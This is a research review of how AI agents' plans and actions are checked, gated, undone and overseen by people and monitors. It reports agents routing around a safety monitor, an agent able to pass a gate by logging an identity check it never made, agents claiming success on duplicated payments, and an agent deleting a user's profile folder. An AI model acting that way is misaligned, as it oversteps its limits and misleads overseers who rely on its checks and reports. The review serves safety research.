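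The temporal logic added very little. Without it, Claude's version had 9.8 order errors per plan instead of 9.5. The paper's own example suggests why. The model translates "Heat water, add tea, serve" as

F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve)

which means that each event must happen at some point. A plan that serves the cup before heating the water satisfies this formula. Although a program checks each formula, it checks only the syntax. The checker then uses the formula just as a source of event names, so even a correct statement about order might have had little effect.

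The short window also limits which errors the checker can find. In the SIMMER plan where the agent touched raw bacon at step 14 and bread at step 46, the two actions are too far apart to fit in a window of five steps on either side. Widening the window is not an easy fix, because the checker's accuracy score (F1) fell from 0.65 with a window size of five to 0.54 with seven.

The order-error figures also need caution, because the researchers compared each plan with a single reference plan, position by position. One harmless extra step at the start puts nearly every later action out of position, and each of those counts as an error. The fall from 16.5 to 9.5 therefore shows that the plans became more like the reference, which is only loosely related to whether they broke fewer dependencies.

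### A critic for tool calls

Rezaeian and colleagues used a more direct measure, the share of runs in which every tool call was valid. The table compares GPT-5.4 agents that had to follow a plan, with and without a critic checking the plan first.

| Test | Clean runs, unchecked plan | Clean runs, checked plan | Success, unchecked plan | Success, checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 47% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
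| ToolSandbox | 48% | 94% | 69% | 63% |
| Customer service (τ³-bench) | 93% | 93% | 51% | 46% |

The critic prevented most invalid calls on the first two tests, and did the same with weaker models. For Llama 4 Maverick, the share of clean runs on BFCL rose from 5% to 88%. This could matter a great deal where a failed call charges a card or locks an account.

Success rates changed much less. With the critic, about 74 of GPT-5.4's 200 ToolSandbox runs failed, and only 11 of those contained an invalid call. In the rest, the software accepted the agent's calls, but they did not complete the task. A critic that checks whether each call is possible will miss most such failures.

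The customer service tasks, in which an agent helps airline or retail customers, showed no consistent benefit. A separate experiment on all 164 of these tasks gave every version of the agent the same initial plan and varied the critic. Using GPT-5.4 as the critic for up to five rounds changed the share of clean runs by 0.006 (95% interval −0.018 to 0.030). It added about 40,700 tokens and three minutes of model time per task.

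Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans become outdated during these conversations. A customer may turn down the flight the agent planned to book, or a seat may sell out. The other tests depend more on combining tools in ways the agent can work out beforehand. This explanation is a conjecture that the researchers did not test.

A simpler explanation is that 93% of GPT-5.4's runs were already clean, which left little to improve. But that cannot explain the results for Llama 4 Maverick, which had only 60% clean runs without the critic and 51% with it.

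Approval itself may also affect an agent's performance. In one version of the experiment, a program accepted every plan without checking it, and the agent received a message that its plan had been accepted. Success fell by 7.3 percentage points (interval 1.2 to 14.0). An agent with an approved plan may be slower to abandon it when the customer wants something else. This is only a guess, because the message also changed the agent's instructions in other ways, but a critic's approval should probably come with a reminder that circumstances can change.

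### Why early self-critique failed

Research from 2023 and 2024 gave good reasons to distrust language models' judgments of their own plans. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 write a plan, criticise it and try again, for up to 15 rounds. On block-stacking tasks, self-critique raised the success rate from 40% to 55%, while feedback from the VAL validator raised it to as much as 87%. When the names in the tasks were disguised, self-critique lowered the success rate from 4% to zero. GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 valid plans for the disguised tasks, often because it misjudged whether an action's preconditions held.

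Even a fairly low error rate can be a serious problem when the planner keeps trying. In a separate test on ordinary block-stacking plans, GPT-4 accepted 18.6% of the invalid ones. If a planner never finds a valid plan, and the critic accepts each invalid one with an independent probability f, the chance that it accepts at least one within k rounds is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

When f is 0.186, this is 64% after five rounds. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), 38 of 100 final plans were invalid, but the critic had accepted them.

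In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) got much better results with late-2024 models. They told the model to look up each action's preconditions, check them, apply the action and write out the resulting state. With a majority vote among five critiques, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on block-stacking tasks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. It reached 91.5% when the plan validator VAL replaced the model's own judgement.

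On a set of slightly larger tasks, the detailed instructions raised success from about 56% to 79.5%. A prompt that asked for a careful evaluation but left out both the rules and the instruction to verify each action reached only 57.5%. The model rarely rejected good plans, and most of its remaining mistakes came from accepting bad ones, as in the earlier studies.

A theoretical result may help explain why writing out the state matters. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) proved that transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, can learn to check plans longer than those in their training data if every effect of an action always changes something. A model can then tell whether a fact is true by counting the actions that add it and those that delete it.

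Counting actions fails if some of them can be redundant. If a cook washes a clean board twice and then puts raw chicken on it, the board is dirty despite two washes and one contamination, because only the last change matters. Sarrof and colleagues proved that for some sets of rules like this, transformers should not be expected to learn a method that works for longer plans. Small models they trained on plans of up to 100 actions behaved as predicted on plans of up to 200. Those models had to judge each plan immediately after reading it. A model that writes down the state after each action only has to update the last state it wrote, so the result does not rule out reliable checking by reasoning models.

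### What newer models still miss

Newer reasoning models can repair their plans well, but they don't always notice when a repair is necessary. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) had agents write plans for the travel and shopping tasks from DEEPPLANNING, compare each plan with what their tools returned, revise the part that had gone wrong and check the final answer against every requirement. In one version, the model decided for itself which requirements it had missed. In the other, the benchmark's scoring program listed the missed requirements without explaining how to meet them.

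| Claude Opus 4.6 | No added checks | Model judges itself | Scoring program lists unmet requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel (average score out of 100) | 86.0 | 89.3 | 96.2 |
| Shopping (tasks solved) | 50.8% | 55.8% | 98.3% |

In the shopping tasks, the model could correct almost every mistake once it knew which requirement it had missed, but it found few by itself. The last column is an upper limit because the scoring program has exact information that would not usually be available. Still, the gap between 55.8% and 98.3% suggests detecting errors is now a bigger problem than fixing them, at least on these tasks.

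Some errors occur because the model does not reason at the right moment. In 27 failed travel runs, the agent retrieved the correct value from a tool but then wrote a wrong one in the itinerary. With Claude's usual thinking settings, all extended thinking took place on the first turn, and 99.2% of the steps that wrote the final plan involved none. Tripling the thinking budget did not consistently improve results. A separate check at the end can help simply by making the model reason again once it has all the facts.

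That final check was the most useful part of the procedure. Removing it lowered the travel scores by an average of 13.3 points across five models. Opus 4.6 dropped to 76.4, below its score with no added checks, so the other stages may lower scores if nothing checks their result.

### False alarms

If a checker reports a problem that does not exist, the planner may make a good plan worse by trying to fix it. In SIMMER, revision raised the share of Gemini 3 Flash's plans without a failure from 17% to 27%, but it also raised the average number of failures per plan. Revision must therefore have repaired some plans and damaged others. Irreversible failures nearly tripled, from 0.24 to 0.66 per plan.

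A critic's objections can become less reliable as planners improve. Zhang, Popa and colleagues examined the critic in an earlier system called SE-Agent. With the weakest model, 99% of its objections were justified, but this fell to 49% as the models became stronger. On Claude Opus 4.6, 40 of the critic's 95 unjustified corrections lowered the score. In a typical case, the critic objects to a flight and the agent rewrites the whole trip, losing sights or meal times that were already correct.

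Some of this is probably simple arithmetic. Suppose a critic detects 90% of bad plans and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If a fraction b of all plans are bad, the share of its objections that are justified is

0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b))

When 90% of plans are bad, nearly 99% of the critic's objections are justified. When only 10% are bad, half of the objections are false alarms, even though the critic is just as accurate. A critic that helped last year's model could therefore make a better model's plans worse. Changing only the steps that the critic objects to reduces the damage, and so does asking the critic for evidence, such as the exact precondition that fails.

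### Does a checker share the planner's blind spots?

A critic model catches more of a planner's mistakes when its own errors are independent of the planner's. If a planner makes a certain mistake in 10% of plans and an independent critic overlooks it 20% of the time, only 2% of plans should get through with the mistake. But if the planner makes the mistake because it lacks some piece of knowledge, a critic based on the same model will probably lack that knowledge too, and nearly all of the flawed plans will get through.

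The experiments suggest that how well a model can check a plan depends on the type of mistake. The models that Bohnet and colleagues tested had the full rules in the prompt, so their errors were slips in applying them, and the same model caught most of these on a second reading. The latent failures in SIMMER came partly from unstated rules. The questions about hazards reduced these failures, but tracking the state more carefully did not. For such errors, a list of past failures may help more than another reading by the same model.

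Using a different model as the critic does not always improve results. When GPT-4.1 checked GPT-5.4's plans on the customer service tasks, the share of clean runs did not change, and the success rate fell by 8.5 percentage points. GPT-4.1 is an older and weaker model, so this does not show whether an equally capable critic from another developer would miss different errors, and none of these experiments tested that directly.

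A checker that receives only the agent's own account of what has happened can also inherit the agent's errors about the state. Using a better model may help more than adding a layer of checking. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, success varied more between models than between prompting methods or agent designs.

### Predicting the result of a web action

Some web agents simulate an action before taking it. A language model, called a world model in this role, predicts the result of each action the agent is considering, such as clicking a particular button, and the agent chooses the action with the best predicted result. *WebSynthesis* (2025) lists WebDreamer and WMA as early examples. It explains that such predictions can help an agent avoid irreversible mistakes and make fewer trial visits to real pages, but that they are only as reliable as the world model is realistic.

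Websites are hard to simulate realistically because they change often and a button's effect can depend on the customer's account. A model trained a year ago may predict a checkout page that no longer exists. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) describes R-WoM, a system that looks up relevant information before predicting, to reduce invented and outdated details in its predictions.

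A prediction can also be accurate without helping the agent choose. On a shopping site, the "save for later" and "remove" buttons both take an item out of the basket, so the prediction "the basket no longer contains the item" is correct for either, although only the first keeps the item for later. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) argues that training should reward predictions that distinguish between possible actions, rather than predictions that reproduce the next page in a fixed format. Its benchmark compares the predicted result of an action with several real pages, each reached by a different action from the same starting point. The prediction passes if it matches the page that the action led to.

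Predicting only the next page would still miss many dependency errors, since the harm often appears much later. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) has a model forecast everything that would follow from a proposed action, up to the end of the task. In principle, this could reveal that deleting an old record now will block a refund ten steps later. But each extra step adds another chance of a wrong prediction.

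This forecaster receives the state of the browser, the proposed action and the agent's own summaries of what it has seen, planned and done, but not the web pages themselves. If a summary is wrong, the forecast is based on the same error. The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" would have reported that it had asked Alex and was waiting for a reply. A forecaster given that summary could reasonably predict that a reply would arrive soon.

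## Checking each action as it is taken, and undoing mistakes

A plan can pass every check before it runs and still fail because it depends on facts that nobody knew at the time or that have since changed. On the database server, another administrator might put 150 GB of files on the disk an hour after someone approved the plan, leaving too little space for the conversion. An agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one has no complete plan to check in advance.

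One solution is a gate, a program between the agent and its tools that checks each action against the current state just before it runs. Before the conversion, the gate would measure the free space, find 150 GB, block the command and tell the agent that the conversion needs 200 GB. The agent could then free up space. Without the gate, the conversion might fill the disk and crash halfway.

### A gate for coding agents

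Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, built a gate for agents that work on Python code. If φ(a) is the set of conditions that action a relies on, the gate looks for the ones that are false in the current state s:

H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : p is false in s}

For an agent to run a script, for example, the script and the packages it imports have to be present. The gate derives these conditions from the command and the script, then checks for the files and packages without running anything. If it can't determine whether a condition holds, it allows the action.

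In one run, the agent tried to run a test script that imported repro_app, a package it had not created yet. The gate blocked the command and reported the missing package, and the agent created it before trying again. Ten steps later, the agent tried to run tests from a file that did not exist. After another message from the gate, the agent found the project's real test program.

Shan and colleagues found at least one such mistake in 44% of 4,398 runs by an older coding agent. When the agent recovered, it typically needed three steps to do so.

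On 2,508 labelled actions, the gate caught 72.2% of the faulty ones, and 94.0% of its flags were correct. It usually took about 1.5 milliseconds per action. Language models doing the same job took 14 to 18 seconds and were less accurate. Most misses occurred because the gate failed to extract a condition, such as a file name inside an option, from the command or code.

Agents used the messages well in live runs, where their first replacement for a blocked action worked in 45 of 46 cases. The gate reduced running time by 15.8% on 79 tasks where it had found a fault, but the agent solved 48 tasks with or without it. That is unsurprising, because most of the blocked commands would have produced an error message anyway. A gate should help more where a failed action does damage, as with the conversion that crashes halfway.

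Such gates mostly catch wrong references rather than ordering errors. *ToolGate* (2026) checks preconditions for agents with many tools. Invented values, such as a made-up file identifier, accounted for 8.4% of its rejections, and skipped prerequisite steps accounted for 4.1%.

### Commands and stale edits

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested simple checks on terminal commands and code changes. The command checker tests whether the syntax is valid and whether the program is installed and accepts the options given. On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

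All the false alarms came from the options test, because the checker takes its list of options from help texts that it can't always parse completely. The other two tests caught half of the invalid commands. Althoubi therefore recommends letting those two tests block a command, while the options test only issues a warning.

Four-fifths of the test commands were invalid. If only 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, about two-thirds of those the checker flagged would be false alarms. Althoubi also made the invalid commands by altering valid ones, so they may not resemble agents' real mistakes.

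The results for code edits involve a less obvious dependency. Suppose an agent reads a file, then plans to add a line near the top and replace lines 40 to 52. The first edit moves everything below it down by one line. The second edit then overwrites the line just above the intended code and leaves the last line of that code in place. Neither edit produces an error message.

This is an undone prerequisite. The second edit relied on the code being at lines 40 to 52, which was true when the agent read the file, but the first edit made it false.

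Althoubi tested 640 edits to 224 Python files. When the lines had shifted by one, edits addressed by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. As long as the tool required a reliable match, edits that quoted the text to replace, or the lines around it, never changed the wrong place. They either worked or failed with a message. Quoting the text lets the tool check the edit's prerequisite, that the quoted text is present, when it makes the edit.

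A tool that accepts approximate matches loses some of this protection. One such tool put 2.3% of single edits in the wrong place, and 39% of edits that changed several parts of a file. When an edit identified the function to replace by name, the tool changed a different function with the same name 12.7% of the time, even though nothing had moved.

Althoubi's strictest tool made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51% of single edits after the file had changed, compared with 98% for approximate matching. This is usually a good trade, because the agent can reread the file and retry a refused edit.

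An agent that has to use line numbers can work from the bottom of the file upwards, so that no edit moves the lines a later edit needs. This doesn't help if someone else is editing the same file. Althoubi did not measure how often such shifts happen in agents' work, so the 99.1% is not an estimate of how often agents corrupt files.

### Valid actions at the wrong time

A gate that tests only whether a command can run would let the agent delete the old copy of the database before checking the new one. Althoubi states that the checker cannot catch a valid command that has a harmful effect.

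A gate can enforce the order of actions if someone writes the rule and the gate keeps a record of earlier actions. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tests a gate that blocks every tool that changes data until the agent has successfully logged a check of the user's identity. Without the gate, the agent often skipped this step. But an agent could still get past the gate by logging a check that it never carried out.

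The state can also change between the test and the action. A gate may check that a seat is free, and another customer may book it before the agent does. It is safer for the service to test and act in a single step, for example by updating a record only if nobody has changed it since the agent read it.

Blocking bad actions does not always produce good results either. The survey by Dantas and colleagues describes a study of customer service agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, but it illustrates a general limit of gates, which can reject a step without providing a better plan.

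### Three ways to undo a step

Some mistakes will get past any check, so an agent also needs ways to undo them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state that the agent can restore. A compensating action reverses the effect of an earlier one, as when the agent cancels a booking. The agent can also work on a disposable copy, so that the original changes only after a person or a program approves the result.

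| Action | Restoring a checkpoint | Compensating action | Disposable copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a local file | Works | Works if the old text is known | Works |
| Delete a database | Works if the checkpoint includes the data | Needs a surviving backup | Works if there is room for a copy |
| Book a flight | Does not cancel it | Cancel, perhaps for a fee | Can only delay the booking |
| Charge a card | Does not return the money | Refund | Can only delay the charge |
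| Send a message | Does not recall it | Send a correction | Can only delay the message |

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) classifies actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. *POLAR* (2026) gives each action a score instead, because reversibility is a matter of degree. A flight booking can be cancelled, for instance, but there may be a fee, and the same seat may no longer be available.

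Few agent systems include a way to undo actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found a rollback mechanism in only 27.

Compensation requires a record of the agent's actions and the right order for reversing them. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe an agent that books a flight and a hotel for a trip but cannot get a car. Their program logs every tool call and pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". When a step fails, the program retries it and then looks for an alternative. If neither works, the program cancels the earlier bookings, starting with those that depend on others, and reports to the agent what it has done.

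In one test, the agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. The correct response was to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary agent never did this in three attempts, even with instructions about recovery, while the agent with RAC did it twice. But with GPT-5.4, the agent with RAC failed all three times, so this test is only weak evidence that RAC helps.

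RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating tool. This is risky because tools with irreversible effects have no compensating tool either. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives email as the standard example, and notes that compensation gets harder when several agents act at once. If one agent books a flight and another arranges a meeting around it, cancelling the flight spoils the second agent's work.

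Having the agent work on a disposable copy avoids some of these problems because its mistakes never reach the original. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines such a copy with an outbox that holds messages and other outward actions until the program has checked the whole task. Discarding the changes took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume correctly in all 15 checks across five scripted runs.

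The outbox works less well when a later step needs a reply. For example, an agent can't use a flight's confirmation number while the booking is still waiting in the outbox. A disposable copy of the database would cause the same problem as the local backup, because it also needs disk space.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Restoring an agent's memory does not change anything outside the agent. Suppose the program saves a checkpoint, the agent pays an invoice, and then the program crashes. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it may pay again. If the program instead records the payment first and crashes before sending it, the restored agent will skip a payment that was never made. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found both failures and concluded that reordering the checkpoint and the payment cannot solve the problem. The restored agent may also make a different choice from the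 same checkpoint, because language models choose their words partly at random.

The same uncertainty arises without a crash when a service carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. Sah and colleagues simulated this in 12 tasks, including a subscription renewal and a bank transfer. When two small Llama models simply retried after the error, they duplicated an effect in 53% of trials. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 did so in 58%.

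The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the program attaches to a request. If a service receives the same label twice, it carries out the request only once. When every service in the test supported these keys, the two newer models recovered in 97% of trials on tasks they could otherwise complete, compared with 21% when they simply retried.

The keys have to identify the intended action correctly. Sah and colleagues calculated them from the task and the details of the request. If a restored agent changes the amount slightly, the service will treat the request as a new payment. The service would also count two deliberate payments of the same amount to the same person within one task as one.

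Keys also don't help when a job stops halfway. In four tasks with several parts, agents that retried after such an interruption never recovered, with or without ordinary keys. Checking the state before each retry raised the recovery rate to 26%, but every recovery came from one task in which the agent could both find out what had already happened and finish the rest.

The high rate of duplicates is partly due to the retry rule in that test. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) told frontier models to act exactly once. When the models could check whether a lost request had taken effect, they duplicated it in only 0.5% of episodes.

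Checking whether a payment had gone through did not help when the first request was still in transit. The agent would find no payment and pay again, and then the first payment would arrive. Frontier models duplicated the effect in 56% of these episodes. Li proved that checking alone cannot guarantee a single payment unless there is a limit on how long a request can remain in transit. Offering an idempotency key for every such action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents reported success in 90% of the episodes with duplicates, so their reports are a poor way to find these errors.

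### How well agents repair mistakes

An agent that can undo a mistake may not do so. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated customer service, phone apps and other tool-calling tasks. They restored the state just after each error and had 12 models continue from there. In one case, the earlier agent had switched on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the tool had reported success.

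The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, fully recovered in 16% of its runs without help and in 27% with a repair plan. A full recovery meant correcting the error and finishing the task, and in customer service also telling the user. Telling the models that an error had occurred, or even where, made little difference to most of them. Overall, the models corrected 2% of errors without help and 11% with a plan.

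Those rates include 15 errors that were impossible to fix and 57 for which the researchers neither found a fix nor ruled one out. On the customer service and function-calling errors with a known fix, the best model recovered in 54% of runs with a plan. Most runs began with another model's mistake, so they do not measure how well an agent repairs its own mistakes.

Agents sometimes finished the task without repairing the damage. In 40 of 84 successful runs on the phone app tasks, they left the original error in place, and in some cases that error was a duplicate payment. Agents with a repair plan corrected the error in 84 function-calling runs, but later reversed the correction in 13 of them.

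Dokme and colleagues traced 30 runs state by state and found nine errors for which they could identify exactly when a fix became impossible. In all nine, the erroneous action itself made the error unfixable, so only a check before the action could have helped. Another 14 errors remained fixable until the end of the run, so a later check could still have helped.

Training can improve a model's recovery from mistakes. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) saved the states that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, left behind when it failed at terminal tasks. A stronger model continued from those states, and the small model learned from about 6,000 successful repairs. In a second stage, the small model practised on its own new failures, making 16 attempts from each saved state and receiving a reward for each attempt that passed the task's tests.

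The model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 34.8%. Reinforcement learning without the practice on failed states reached 28.0%, which suggests that this practice helps. Even after training, the agent recovered from at most 32% of errors in every category except the misuse of commands. Another weakness is that the reward depends on passing the task's tests, which an agent can often do without cleaning up all the damage.

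### A clean-up that deleted the user's files

Undoing a mistake is also a plan with prerequisites. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to back up a computer. The agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to delete it, but instead deleted the developer's whole profile folder and apologized for what it called a typo.

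The agent was apparently using a Unix-style terminal on Windows, where /c/Users and C:\Users are two names for the same folder. It expected the second form and mistook the first for a temporary backup. This account comes from the developer's Reddit post, so the details are uncertain.

Deleting the folder that holds a misplaced backup is safe only if the folder contains nothing else. The agent could have checked this by listing the contents. A gate that checked only whether the command was valid and the folder existed would have allowed the deletion. A stricter gate could log the files the agent creates and let it delete only those.

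The agent could also have tested a new backup before removing the old one, as in the five-step database plan. Moving the folder to the recycle bin instead of deleting it would have made even the wrong choice reversible. A misplaced backup does little harm beyond taking up disk space, so the agent could have left it there and asked the developer what to do.

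## What human reviewers and independent monitors catch

The agent that deleted the developer's profile folder could have asked first. Whether asking helps depends on what the agent shows the person and how carefully the person looks at it. People can approve an agent's plan before it starts, approve single actions while it works, or review the run after it finishes.

### What each form of review shows

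A person who reads the database server plan "convert the database, then delete the old copy" can notice that it has no backup step. But the plan may not include the conditions it depends on, such as how much disk space it needs, and a step like "back up the database" doesn't specify which disk the backup goes to.

A prompt to approve the conversion command comes at the right moment and could include the current free space. But it looks the same whether or not the agent has tested a backup, because it doesn't show where the command falls in the sequence of steps. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the prompt in most commercial products is just the raw command on one line, which gives people less information than a plan or a preview of file changes.

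The record of a finished run contains the whole sequence of steps and their results, but it is long, and the old copy of the database is already gone by the time the run ends.

Even after a reviewer approves a plan, the agent may carry out its steps in a different order. In *From Plan to Action* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a plan that put fixing a bug before reproducing it. An agent using the model Devstral-small reproduced the bug first anyway, which was arguably the better order.

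### Plausible plans with a flaw

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people notice flaws in an agent's plan. In a simulation, 248 online participants each worked through six everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model at the time. About half could edit the agent's plans, and the rest had to accept them. About half of each group could check and change individual actions as the agent carried out the plan. All participants reported whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

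Three of the original plans had a flaw. The ranges in the table cover the groups with and without control over single actions.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Trusted the plan (people who could not edit) | Correct runs without editing | Correct runs with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 80–89% | 0% | 10–13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | No step to look up the card number | 79–89% | 72–78% | 66–75% |
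| Book a TV repair | Needless last step | 90–97% | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| Set alarms | None | 94–97% | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Book flights | None | 84–87% | 91–98% | 90–92% |
| Plan a trip | None | 81% | 6–23% | 3–22% |

People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the correct ones. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The plan put both transactions in one main step, but the agent could take only one action per main step, so it never sold the dollars. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet few of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result.

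The credit card plan lacked a prerequisite step. The user had given only the last five digits of the card, so the agent had to look up the full number before it could pay. Most runs were correct even when nobody could edit the plan, presumably because the agent looked up the number anyway, so trusting the plan was less of a mistake than it seems.

Editing made some good plans worse. In the alarm task, it lowered both plan quality and the share of correct runs. Across all tasks, people deleted steps 394 times and added them only 183 times, although two of the three flawed plans needed an extra step. Being able to edit also did not make people better at judging which plans to trust.

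In a trip-planning task, the plan was correct but the agent then chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request, so nobody could have found the error by reading the plan. Letting people check individual actions raised the share of correct runs from 3–6% to 22–23%, but most people still let the wrong choice through.

He and colleagues think the plans' clear structure made them look reliable. One participant admitted they mostly left the plans alone because they "looked fine". None of the flawed plans had the right steps in the wrong order, so the study does not show whether people would notice that kind of error.

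### Planning together with the agent

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that offers three forms of review. The agent proposes a list of steps in plain language, which the user can edit, discuss or accept. The interface asks for approval before actions that may be irreversible, and afterwards the user can review the agent's actions and screenshots.

The median plan had only two steps on three of the four benchmarks the researchers used, so most dependencies between individual clicks and commands would not appear in the text that the user approves.

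A well-informed reviewer can help a great deal. On 162 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, an agent solved 30.3% alone and 51.9% with help from a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written solution plan for each task. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so better planning explains only part of the gain.

Real users probably catch fewer errors. In a study with 12 people, participants often edited the plans, but usually to add their own preferences. They liked being able to edit, though some found that the agent ignored their changes. Adding a preference, such as a favorite shop, doesn't require checking the plan for missing prerequisites, and the study did not measure how well people do that.

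### How often people simply approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands in these prompts are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers might have been more careful with their own projects, and Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most approval prompts with an automatic check. Even so, people who approve an obviously dangerous command seem unlikely to notice a reasonable one that comes too early.

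Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they seem to look at plans more carefully. But a rejection may only mean that the user wanted something different, as with many of the edits in Magentic-UI.

Some approval prompts are hard to judge even for a careful reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 incident reports in that study. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31.

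*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that users may repeatedly approve actions because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. A system that learns from past approvals could then allow actions its users never wanted.

People outside the software industry also approve many actions they did not ask for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. Most let the agent phone the airport, which does little harm, but 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

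Rules set in advance give little protection if they only postpone the decision. Another group set rules for actions such as spending and deleting. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the system referred to them.

### When the harm depends on earlier steps

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that resembles an ordering error. In its example, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

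Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules. Four groups saw different amounts of information.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
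| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information, which also took people longer to read. Linking the relevant steps may have helped further, but the difference could be due to chance (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer forbidden approvals to 3.8 points more). The groups with and without links both approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several earlier steps. Real reviewers may do worse than these volunteers, because dangerous requests are much rarer in ordinary work.

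Sending the raw rows would be wrong in any order, so these are not ordering errors. But reviewers face a similar difficulty with ordering errors. To judge a request to delete the old database, they have to connect it with a check that should have come earlier.

### Reviewing a finished run

People who review finished runs have the most information but still miss errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, using Magentic-UI or displays based on it.

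In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs it couldn't find the youth price, which the calculation depended on, and nothing stopped it from continuing with an estimate. Only three of the six users noticed.

In the next study, the researchers gave people completed runs and asked whether the answers were correct. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a summary linked to screenshots, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of this variation. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

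The researchers then combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record of the run. People found errors faster with this interface but were only slightly more accurate, judging 37 of 48 answers correctly compared with 35 with the ordinary display. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6). A clearer display can therefore make people overestimate how much they have checked.

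No published experiment appears to have put plan steps in the wrong order and counted how many human reviewers noticed. Such plans would be easy to make. *APTBench* (2025) has a language model reorder correct plans so that a step comes before another it depends on, but uses the results to test models rather than human reviewers.

### Monitors that do not get tired

An independent monitor is a program or model that checks an agent's work without taking part in it. For example, auto mode in Claude Code replaces most permission prompts with a classifier that reviews each action. In the test with planted commands, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous ones, and its performance did not decline over a session. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

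The classifier also receives some information about the state. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, it receives the repository's status. This should help it detect when the agent is about to destroy something the agent needs.

The monitor behind Hossain and colleagues' interface uses no language model and records which files the agent used to make each new file. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its record of the accumulated state. The complete version raised 5 false alarms on 120 legitimate requests. The monitor looks for forbidden uses of data, so it would need additional rules to catch a backup made too late.

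### Unused evidence in 95 failed runs

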